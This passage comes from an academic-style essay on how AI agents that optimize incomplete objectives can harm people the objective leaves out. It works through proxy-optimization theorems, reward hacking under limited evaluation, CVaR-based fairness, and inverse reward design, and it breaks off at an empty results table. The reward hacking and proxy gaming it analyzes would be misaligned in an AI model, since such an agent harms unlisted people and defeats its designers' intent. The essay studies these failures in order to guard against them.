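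The 20 in the bottom row of the table also depends on the weights. If the agent counts the first party ten times as much as each of the others, it gives that party 9.9 and the other three about 1 each, for a total of 12.8. Those three are far worse off than before, even though all four parties are on the list. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about complete lists with bad trade-offs. A state is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody losing. When welfare levels are bounded, optimizing some proxy that rises with everybody's welfare will drive the total to $\eta$ or below exactly when some Pareto-optimal state has a total of $\eta$ or less.

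In the four-party example, giving one party everything is Pareto-optimal, so a complete list can lead to a total of 10, the same as a list of one. Cross and colleagues say they show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also note that a complete list at least guarantees a Pareto-optimal result.

### How far the agent pushes

The model does not specify the order in which the agent reallocates units, which matters a good deal if somebody stops it early. At the start, the four parties use only 64 of the 100 units. If two parties are listed, the agent could first spend the spare 36 units on them, raising each to 5.8 and the total to 19.7 without taking anything from the other two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an agent that holds every unlisted attribute fixed cannot lower true utility by raising a suitably chosen proxy. Once the spare units run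 out, the agent has to take from the unlisted parties to give the listed ones more, and the total falls from 19.7 to 14.1.

The last part of the decline harms the unlisted parties most for each unit the listed parties gain. As the two unlisted parties each fall from 1 to 0, they lose 2 in total, while the listed parties gain only 0.14. An agent that settled for 99% of its maximum could therefore leave each unlisted party at 1, and one that settled for 90% could leave each at about 3.1.

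This is an argument for agents that optimize less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which pick an action from some top fraction instead of always taking the best. But an agent that settles for 90% could still leave the unlisted parties at 0 and waste the rest of the budget.

### When the total falls too

Theorem 1 covers who loses. Theorem 2 deals with when the losses must outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization $u$-costly if it ends with true utility at or below the number $u$. They then look at the states that are affordable and worth at least $u$:

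$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

Theorem 2 concerns whether this set is compact, meaning here that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. If it is compact, moving far enough in any direction leads either to an infeasible state or to one worth less than $u$. The floors are not part of the set's definition.

The set is compact for every $u$ if and only if sufficiently low floors always make optimization arbitrarily costly. This second condition means that for any number $u$, any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits somebody, and any unlisted party $k$, there is a level $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever $k$'s floor is below $B$.

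The proof that compactness leads to harmful optimization extends the earlier trick. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy value. If $k$'s floor is low enough, the agent can raise the proxy above that value by taking a little more from $k$ and giving it to a listed party. No state worth $u$ or more has a proxy value that high, so an agent that reaches the proxy's maximum must end in a state worth less than $u$.

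In a two-party example from Neth, the parties have welfare $x$ and $y$, and the total is $x + y$. The constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so each further unit of a party's welfare takes twice as much of the shared resource as the one before. The agent's objective lists only $x$, so the agent pushes $y$ down to its floor. If that floor is 0, $x$ reaches 4.25 and the total is 4.25. With a floor of −1, $x$ reaches 4.29 and the total drops to 3.29. With a floor of −5, $x$ reaches 4.32 and the total is −0.68. The listed party's welfare stays below 4.33 however much the unlisted party loses.

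Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can be enough for compactness, provided the benefit from each further unit of resource shrinks toward zero as a party's welfare rises. Their proof also requires utility and cost to be sums of separate terms for each party, and the marginal cost of welfare to stay above some fixed positive amount. Diminishing returns seem realistic for many goods. For example, a street's tenth delivery of the morning is presumably worth less than its first.

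### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because the theorem only guarantees damage if some floor is low enough, which it might not be. In his example with floors at 0, the total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both parties start at 3. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, because the agent reaches the unlisted party's floor before it can do more damage. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why the total falls in only one of them.

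The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If nothing can be worse than −100, then every feasible state is worth at least −100. Those states extend downward without limit if we ignore the floors, so the set isn't compact. Neth replaces $x + y$ with an S-shaped function of $x + y$ that stays between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. The agent still moves the world to the same corner, and people still prefer the middle. The theorem no longer applies, but it would be odd if the harm depended on whether utility has a lower limit.

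He proposes two other conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unlisted feature is above its floor. If it holds, Theorem 1 implies that an agent that converges cannot reach the best state. Actual Balance requires that some unlisted feature is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. If it holds, optimization eventually makes things worse than doing nothing would.

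Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. True utility stands for the best deal for everyone, and the proxy stands for the best deal for the people it represents. Minimal Balance is then the claim that the best overall deal gives at least one unrepresented person something. This claim is modest, since the other unrepresented people could still get nothing. The comparison is nearly literal for a stakeholder vector, because its features are people.

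In the four-party example with three parties listed, Minimal Balance holds because the best state gives the fourth party 5. Actual Balance fails because leaving the fourth party at 0 can produce a total of 17.3, which is more than 16. If 0 for the fourth party should count as −5, that total falls to 12.3 and Actual Balance holds.

With two parties listed, Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but losses can also happen without it. There is a state within the budget in which only the third party is at 0 and the others share the budget, again for a total of 17.3. The same is true of the fourth party, so neither unlisted party satisfies the condition alone. But the agent puts both at 0, and the total falls to 14.1. A condition on all the unlisted parties together would cover this case.

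Neth measures the damage in two ways. The ideal proxy loss compares the final state with the best feasible state, and the actual proxy loss compares it with the starting point. With three parties listed, the ideal loss is 2.7 and the actual loss is −1.3, which is a gain. With two listed, the losses are 5.9 and 1.9. Someone who calls an incomplete list harmful could mean either comparison, and with three parties listed, the two give opposite answers.

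Both of Neth's losses also concern the total, and one of his examples shows why that isn't enough for a stakeholder vector. The constraint is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$. With floors at 0, the agent gives all 5 units to $y$, and true utility reaches its maximum of 10. Neth correctly says that this isn't proxy failure under his definition. But if $x$ is a person's welfare, that person ends up with nothing, as Theorem 1 implies.

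Neth also stresses that these results are about the long run. They don't show how fast an unlisted party's welfare falls, and someone may notice and change the proxy in the meantime.

### Does taking from the unlisted always pay?

Everything so far depends on the assumption that lowering an unlisted party's welfare always frees something a listed party can use. If it doesn't, there is nothing to redirect to the listed parties, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails.

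Even the four-party example meets this assumption only because the floors are at 0. The square of −5 is 25, so pushing a party down to −5 would use a quarter of the budget. An agent with that budget rule would stop at 0 even if the floor were much lower. This is realistic for some harms. Tearing up a flower bed that isn't in the way takes time, and a robot in a hurry has no reason to do it.

The theorem still applies when the saving is very small, though. Slowing down at the puddle might have delayed the passengers of the self-driving car that soaked pedestrians by only a second or two, but that would be enough for an agent that counts only their time to keep its speed. Most ways of being considerate require giving something up, so the assumption is easier to satisfy than it first appears, at least for people the agent meets in the course of its work.

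It is less plausible for people far from the agent's task. Nothing that happens to a resident three miles from the nearest route is likely to speed up a delivery. The agent may also lack the control it has in the model. Neth notes that the optimizer causes every change in the model's world, and that outside causes could keep unlisted features above their floors, although he thinks it unwise to rely on this.

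#### Complementary interests

Sometimes a listed party does better when an unlisted party does better. Suppose a delivery company employs human couriers and its agent counts only completed deliveries. Each courier has 12 hours to divide between rest and work, and the number of deliveries per working hour equals the number of hours rested. With $r$ hours of rest, a courier makes $r(12 - r)$ deliveries. The maximum is 36 deliveries, at 6 hours of rest.

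The objective has no entry for the couriers, but the agent will not work them to exhaustion, because a courier with 5 hours of rest makes only 35 deliveries. It gives them as much rest as is useful for deliveries, regardless of how much they want. If they start with 3 hours of rest, the agent raises it to 6, and the extra rest is a positive externality in the terms of Nokhiz and colleagues. If they start with 9 hours, the agent cuts it to 6.

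So complementary interests can keep an unlisted party's welfare well above the floor, and can even improve it. They protect that party only up to the point where the listed party stops benefiting. If the company later finds a way to deliver without couriers, the couriers' rest no longer helps anyone on the list.

#### Correlated interests

Past data can make interests look complementary when they aren't. Suppose two streets both get fast deliveries in dry weeks and slow ones in wet weeks. Because the weather moves both scores together, a designer who looks at the records might conclude that the first street's score is a good guide to the second's, and list only the first. The agent can't change the weather, but it can raise the first street's score by moving robots there from the second street, which lowers the second street's score.

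The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't require the true utility to rise with the listed features, so it also covers proxies that designers choose because of a correlation. Neth argues that this helps explain why correlations tend to break down under optimization. While an agent has spare resources, it can raise the proxy score without reducing what the proxy leaves out. Once it has used them up, every further gain must come from what the proxy leaves out. Whether the correlation holds depends on how the outcomes respond to the agent's own actions, and records from before the agent began acting may contain little information about that.

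### Extraction and neglect

Economists had studied a milder version of the problem long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some of them are easy to measure. Their example was the controversy over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested. A teacher who does this neglects curiosity because teaching time is limited, not because making students less curious would raise their scores.

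How much damage the incentive does depends on how the tasks interact in the teacher's own costs. Let $B_1$ be the marginal value of teaching basic skills, which the school can measure, and $B_2$ the marginal value of teaching higher-order thinking, which it can't. $C_{12}$ is how much more costly each kind of teaching becomes when the teacher does more of the other kind, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly higher-order teaching becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. If the measurement of basic skills is exact, and the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for them is

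$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

When both values are 1 and the tasks don't interact, the school should pay 1 per unit. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time and the ratio is 0.5, the best rate falls to 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate rises to 1.5, because a reward for basic skills then also encourages higher-order teaching. If effort on the two tasks is perfectly substitutable, the best rate is 0, and the school should pay a fixed salary.

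Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The result relies on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, since a worker "may take pleasure in working up to some limit". A reinforcement learning agent with a reward of zero has no such preferred amount of work, because every policy gives it the same return.

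Another of their examples contains both kinds of harm. A factory pays its workers for each item they produce on machines the factory owns. The workers may fail to maintain the machines, which is neglect. They may also run the machines too hard to raise output, which uses up something the factory already had and is much closer to the extraction in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

The difference matters for what counts as harm. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, and its evaluation covers only $K$ of them. Dimension $i$ has a true weight $w_i$, and if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as though its weights were

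$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the objective that its designers really had in mind. Their Proposition 1 is that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the ideal allocation would, and puts in strictly less whenever both allocations give every dimension some effort.

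For example, suppose two parties each have a true weight of 1, and each party's benefit is the square root of the effort it receives. The agent has 10 units of effort, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the evaluation covers only the first party, with a reward weight of 1. In the ideal allocation, each party gets 5 units and a benefit of 2.24. The agent instead gives 8 units to the listed party and 2 to the unlisted one, whose benefit is 1.41.

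The unlisted party gets less than it should, but more than the 0 it would get if the agent didn't exist. Throughout Wang and Huang's model, effort can't be negative and no effort yields no quality, so the agent can't leave any dimension below where it would be without an agent. Their proposition therefore proves that the unlisted party gets less than the ideal, not that the agent makes it worse off. For example, if a new delivery service is slow on an unlisted street, deliveries there are still no worse than they were before the service existed.

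An unlisted party can still lose if the agent replaces something that served it better. Suppose a human dispatcher gave that party a benefit of 2. When the agent takes over, the party's benefit drops to 1.41, although the agent has taken nothing from it. People who depended on the dispatcher will care more about the drop than about whether it is called neglect.

A rough test for telling extraction from neglect is to ask what would happen if the company switched the agent off and didn't replace it. A resident whose driveway the robots have been blocking would be better off at once, which suggests extraction, while the street with slow deliveries would be worse off or no better, which suggests neglect. The test fails for permanent damage, since switching off a robot doesn't restore a flower bed.

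Wang and Huang also consider what happens when dimensions overlap. If the same reasoning makes an answer both accurate and coherent, an evaluation that covers only accuracy also improves coherence. They conclude that such overlap reduces the shortfall but does not remove it, as long as some uncovered dimensions overlap only imperfectly with the covered ones.

### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents that use tools, such as software that can search, send messages and place orders. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go well or badly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact, the number of dimensions with $T$ tools is at least

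$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Evaluating each dimension uses at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget. The paper's Proposition 2 is that if this budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions evaluated falls toward zero. For example, suppose every pair of tools interacts and the budget covers five checks per tool. With ten tools there are 55 dimensions, and the company can check 91% of them. With a hundred tools there are 5,050 dimensions, and it can check about 10%.

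Giving an agent more tools also gives it more ways to affect people. A delivery agent that can only steer affects the people along its route. If it can also message customers, reserve parking spaces and place orders with restaurants, it affects drivers and kitchen staff too. Some effects will come from using tools together, as when the agent reserves a space and then tells the customer to wait beside it. A stakeholder list that was nearly complete when the agent could only steer may miss most of these effects.

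However, the proposition counts dimensions without weighting them by seriousness. Most of the 5,050 might be trivial, and a company that checked the most serious 10% could prevent far more than 10% of the harm. The result also doesn't show that neglect turns into extraction. It applies to the same model, in which effort is never negative, so the worst that even an agent with a thousand tools can do is fail to help.

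Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score for the agent's whole performance covers only one dimension, however complicated the evaluator is. That seems wrong as a general claim. In the four-party example, the sum over all four parties is a single number, and the agent that maximizes it reaches the best possible total. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also notes that one number can perfectly represent the right ordering for a task. An overall score fails when it doesn't respond to somebody's loss, or responds by the wrong amount, but a single score can avoid both failures. It may still be hard to build an evaluator that responds correctly to thousands of interactions.

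Wang and Huang propose testing their prediction directly by giving the same base model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. If they are right, those qualities should get worse as the number of tools grows. The experimenters would also need to measure how the unlisted parties fared with no agent at all, to find out whether the agent had left them worse off.

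## Whether caution about listed outcomes protects the unlisted

A designer who suspects that her list is incomplete might train a cautious agent to compensate. Whether this helps the people she left out depends on what the agent is cautious about. Optimizing the minimum or the tail average makes it cautious about the listed outcomes. Other methods are designed to protect groups in the data that nobody has named, or to make the agent uncertain whether the list is what the designer wants.

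### Caution about the listed outcomes

Every aggregator, however cautious, gives the same score to two policies that differ only in how they affect an unlisted party. Alamdari and colleagues suggest their worst-case reward for avoiding rare disasters, but that reward is a minimum over the agent's value functions, so a disaster that affects none of them doesn't lower it.

Suppose a policy that destroys an unlisted resident's garden gives every listed party 0.01 more than a policy that spares it. The harmful policy ranks higher under the sum, the minimum and the tail average, however much the garden was worth. If only one listed party gains, the harmful policy still ranks higher under the sum. It ranks higher under the minimum only if that party is the worst-off, and otherwise the two policies tie.

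In the earlier example of four parties with a budget of 100 units, maximizing the sum and maximizing the minimum lead to the same allocation. With three parties listed, the sum is highest when each of them has 5.8 and the fourth has 0. The minimum is also highest there, because any inequality among the three, or any unit spent on the fourth, lowers the smallest of the three entries. Maximizing CVaR at any level gives this allocation too.

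Maximizing the minimum does sometimes take less from unlisted parties than maximizing the sum. Suppose the first party's welfare can't rise above its initial 4. An agent that maximizes the sum still raises the other two listed parties to 6.5 and drives the fourth to 0. An agent that maximizes the minimum gains nothing by taking from the fourth party, because the minimum is already at its limit of 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof doesn't apply here, since it requires a proxy that rises whenever any listed party gains. But the minimum is also 4 in some states where the fourth party has 0, and the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid them. The designer would have to add a rule such as "change nothing unless the minimum rises".

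### Groups that nobody has named

CVaR can do more if the designer applies it to individuals instead of named parties. Suppose she has a record of how 1,000 people are doing, with 20 at −50 and 980 at 10. The mean is 8.8. CVaR at a level of 0.1 is the average of the lowest 100 outcomes, which is (20 × −50 + 80 × 10)/100 = −2.

This is also the lowest average that any group of at least 100 of these people can have. The worst-off group of exactly 100 consists of the people with the 100 lowest outcomes. Anyone added to it has an outcome at least as high as theirs, so a larger group can't have a lower average. In general, for $N$ people with outcomes $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ and a fraction $a$ for which $aN$ is a whole number,

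$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(Y) \;=\; \min_{|S|\,\ge\, aN}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} Y_i \;=\; \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Y)_+\big]\Big\}$$

where $S$ ranges over groups of people and $(\eta - Y)_+$ is how far an outcome falls short of a cutoff $\eta$, or 0 if it doesn't. The last expression is easier to optimize because it doesn't involve searching through groups. In the example, the best cutoff is 10. Twenty people fall short of it by 60, for an average shortfall of 1.2 across all 1,000, and 10 − 1.2/0.1 is again −2. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, prove the corresponding result for losses.

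So if CVaR at 0.1 is −2, every neighborhood, age group or language community that includes at least 100 of these people averages −2 or better. The designer doesn't need to know which groups exist, which is valuable when she isn't allowed to collect that information. Duchi and colleagues give the example of lenders in the United States, who mostly can't ask loan applicants about race.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) was an early use of the idea. It dealt with systems such as speech recognizers, which companies usually train to minimize average error. Speakers with a minority accent get more errors, and some of them stop using the product. The company then retrains it on data with fewer of those speakers, so it works even less well for the ones who remain. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each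 and similar accuracy. Small random differences grew from round to round, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of the groups.

Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimize the worst expected loss over every population that lies within a certain distance of the observed one. They prove that a group's loss cannot exceed this worst case if the distance, measured by a statistic called the chi-square divergence, is at least

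$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_k} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the group's share of users. The resulting objective ignores losses below a cutoff and squares the excess above it, whereas CVaR counts the excess without squaring it. The designer has to guess a lower limit for the smallest group's share. For a 10% share the distance is 81, and for a 2% share it is 2,401, so protecting very small groups means preparing for populations that look very little like the data.

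In the simulation, this method kept accuracy stable at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on people, using autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with these systems and give feedback, then simulated what would happen as users stayed or left. When African-American English was the minority dialect, its median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. Because the workers retyped assigned tweets, the study doesn't show how speakers of either dialect would react to a product they used every day.

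Later methods have kept the same basic aim. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) reports better results for the worst-off group with little loss in overall performance. A survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), describes Blind Pareto Fairness, a method that covers all "sufficiently large" groups. It also finds that helping the worst-off group doesn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups, although some studies have found that it does.

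### Small groups and missing people

The condition "sufficiently large" matters because the 20 people at −50 are too few to fill the worst tenth, which also includes 80 people who are doing fine. Suppose a new policy lowers each of the 20 to −70 and raises everyone else. It improves the mean if the others gain more than about 0.4 each, and CVaR at 0.1 if they gain more than 5 each. CVaR therefore requires a gain about twelve times as large to justify hurting the small group, but it doesn't rule this out. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* describes the same property in auditing, where a CVaR test takes a group's weight into account and is more lenient than a test of the largest gap.

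At a level of 0.02, the worst-off fraction would be exactly these 20 people, and no gain to the others could offset a loss to them. But a smaller fraction is more likely to contain people who were just unlucky. Suppose that instead of 20 people who always get −50, all 1,000 face the same 2% chance of −50 and otherwise get 10. On a typical day, about 20 people will be at −50, and CVaR at 0.1 will again be about −2, even though the policy treats everyone alike. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that this kind of CVaR treats a large enough mass of high losses the same whether it is spread across many cases or comes from a single mishandled one.

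Duchi and colleagues avoid this by estimating the expected loss of people with the same recorded features and then taking the CVaR of those estimates. If people's outcomes differ only by chance, everyone's expected outcome is 8.8, and so is the CVaR. If the same 20 people always get −50 and something in the data distinguishes them, the CVaR is still −2. But if nothing in the data distinguishes them, their losses are averaged with everyone else's outcomes and the CVaR is 8.8 again. Duchi and colleagues recognize this problem. A system that predicts reoffending, for example, might record the type of crime but not income or location. They extend the method to allow for unrecorded differences, but the guarantee gets weaker as those differences matter more.

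All of this also assumes that the 20 people are in the data. If none of them are, the mean is 10 and so is CVaR at every level. If only 5 of them are, CVaR at 0.1 is about 7. Hashimoto and colleagues state that no algorithm can control the worst group's loss if that group has almost no chance of appearing in the sample.

People who fare badly are also more likely to drop out of the data. If the 20 people stop using the service, CVaR rises from −2 to 10, and a company that looks only at its current users will see a large improvement. Hashimoto and colleagues' method reduces this risk by keeping small groups satisfied enough to stay, but it can't help a pedestrian who has never ordered a delivery.

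With CVaR over individuals, the designer therefore no longer has to name the groups, but choosing whose outcomes to collect becomes more important. That choice is often easier than naming groups. A random survey of everyone who lives near the robots' routes would include people from the sixth street even if nobody had thought of that street. It would still miss visitors and any outcomes it didn't cover.

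Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the minority it ends up protecting may not be one that has historically suffered discrimination. The method also gives extra weight to anyone with high losses, and an adversary could create high-loss cases that look like a neglected minority.

### Caution about the list itself

A designer can also have the agent treat the list as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the environment she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which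 she never thought about, and may drive into it if it takes her reward literally.

Their main assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behavior in the training environment. Let $w$ be the true weights on features of the world, such as grass and lava, and $\tilde w$ the weights that Alice wrote down. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it follows $\tilde w$ in training. Then the probability that $w$ is what she wants is

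$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief, $\beta$ measures how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

On a map without lava, the robot encounters no lava under any reward, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the fraction and has no effect. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights are independent, it learns something about grass but remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

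If the robot maximized the average over all possible rewards, its uncertainty would not affect its choice, because this is the same as using the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path with the best worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect of caution in a small experiment, where an agent learns the reward from an expert's demonstrations and one tile on its map has an unknown reward. Under the mean reward, cutting through the tile is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2, so the agent cuts through. When it subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the shortcut is worth only 2.7, so the agent goes around.

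Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on gridworlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had a feature that identified lava directly, but Alice's reward contained no useful information about lava. In the harder tests, the robot had only 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both kinds of test. All the robots did much worse when Alice had based her reward on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

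This result shows that the robot can be cautious about lava only if lava looks different to it in a way that its possible rewards can express, which is the method's main limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method would probably fail if each terrain were described only by its red, green and blue values, because no simple weighting of those values would match what Alice wants. A delivery robot can detect an unfamiliar surface with its camera, but it can't detect that its motor wakes a night-shift worker unless one of its features is related to noise.

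Caution about unfamiliar things also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. A robot that avoids something unfamiliar also has to take another route, which may run down a familiar street whose residents are not on the list.

#### Harms the designer saw but did not count

Unlike lava, which was absent from the training maps, many unlisted parties are present in training. Gardens, for instance, were probably everywhere on the delivery company's test routes. The formula works against unlisted parties that are present in training, as a small example shows.

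Suppose the designer can write one of two rewards. The first counts only time and leads to a 10-minute route through a garden. The second also penalizes damage and leads to a 12-minute route around it. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the garden doesn't matter or that crossing it is as bad as 5 minutes of delay. The designer writes the first reward. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who doesn't care about the garden would write it with probability 0.88, and one who does care would write it with probability 0.05. The robot is now 95% sure that the garden doesn't matter. If there had been no garden on the training route, the robot would still give that a probability of 50%.

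A worst-case planner with a large sample of possible rewards might still avoid the garden, because 5% of the sample would penalize crossing it. But with $\beta = 3$, which assumes a more careful designer, the probability that the garden matters falls to about 1 in 8,000. Greater trust in the designer therefore makes the robot more confident that she meant to leave the garden out. Inverse reward design protects against situations she never considered, but it can make an oversight worse if the overlooked party was there all along. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple, and they plan to study systematic biases.

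#### Later methods

A more recent method drops the requirement that the agent be able to name what might matter. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a reference policy, such as the way a human dispatcher already runs a delivery service. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters. The agent then maximizes its result under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. They prove that its improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

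$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - p^2}$$

where $p$ is how many standard deviations it gains on the proxy and $D$ is the chi-square divergence between what the two policies do. With $r = 0.7$ and $p = 1$, the guarantee is positive only while $D$ is below about 1.96. Beyond that, the agent may have gained on the proxy by doing something that makes the true outcome worse.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version in which the true reward had to be a weighted sum of known features. In their pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy covered infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly they changed, while the true reward also included political cost. When they evaluated both versions using features missing from training, the version with known features lost much of its advantage, while the unrestricted version hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that caution works better when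 it doesn't depend on a list of features.

But the guarantee applies to a single true reward. If that reward is everyone's total welfare, it can rise while an unlisted person loses. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the reference policy, so if the dispatcher already sent couriers across a garden, the agent has no particular reason to stop. Finally, the guarantee depends on the value of $r$, and Liu and colleagues say nobody yet has a principled way to choose it. A proxy that omits many people may be much less correlated with the true reward than its designer believes.

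The agent could also ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes that agents recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a human mentor before doing something irreparable. This requires a measure of how similar two situations are. A sidewalk at noon and the same sidewalk at school time might count as nearly identical if the measure includes only the robot's position and the weather.

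In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for gaps in what people have taught it. People who show the robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at widely varying distances. They might not care about the laptop, or they might have been concentrating on the cup. The robot asks for more demonstrations with the laptop in mind. In a study with 12 participants, the normalized reward rose by 0.021 after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned before asking. The changes are small, and the participants had been told beforehand that the laptop mattered.

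The robot chooses its questions from a list of candidate features it already has. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does too, and it uses the same kind of detection to choose which behaviors people should compare. In one simulation, Merker and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant features from the list before the robot looked for gaps. This saves people from pointless questions about a fork or an apple. But if the language model removed a neighbor's garden as irrelevant to delivering a meal, the robot would never ask about it.

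## Evidence that harm moves to people outside the measure

Leaving people out of an objective doesn't necessarily harm them. A few AI experiments have tested whether it does, and so have some studies of public programs, in which economists followed people the programs didn't serve.

### A bystander in the grid

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They put their assistant in a small grid with two simulated people, the user it serves and a bystander its objective leaves out, and recorded how the bystander fared.

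They measure the bystander's empowerment, which is its influence over where it ends up. If $A^i_{0:H-1}$ are person $i$'s next $H$ actions and $S_H$ is the state of the world after them, the empowerment of $i$ in state $s$ under the assistant's policy $\pi_A$ is

$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A) = I\big(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s\big)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount you learn about one quantity by knowing another. Suppose the bystander is equally likely to step to any of four free squares. Knowing which step it chose then tells you which square it is on, which is 2 bits of information. If boxes surround the bystander, every attempted step leaves it where it was, and its empowerment is 0. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the bystander wants.

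Because an assistant can affect the bystander throughout a run, the researchers add up the bystander's empowerment along the way. They then compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A)\Big], \qquad D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. In the experiments, the reference assistant chooses its actions at random.

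A theorem in the paper gives a condition that guarantees the bystander loses empowerment overall. A tradeoff action raises the user's expected empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, and let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. The bystander loses overall if $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$. For example, if six extra tradeoff actions each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5, the total loss is at least 3, which exceeds a gain of 2 from the other differences.

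This nearly follows from the assumption that the gains are too small to cancel the losses. But it does identify the assistant's choices as the cause. A grid can offer many chances to help the user in ways that harm the bystander, but the bystander may still have no net loss if the assistant seldom takes them.

To see how often assistants take them, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The user and the bystander each walk toward a goal, score a point when they reach it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. One version of the assistant maximizes the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and works toward it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

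| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
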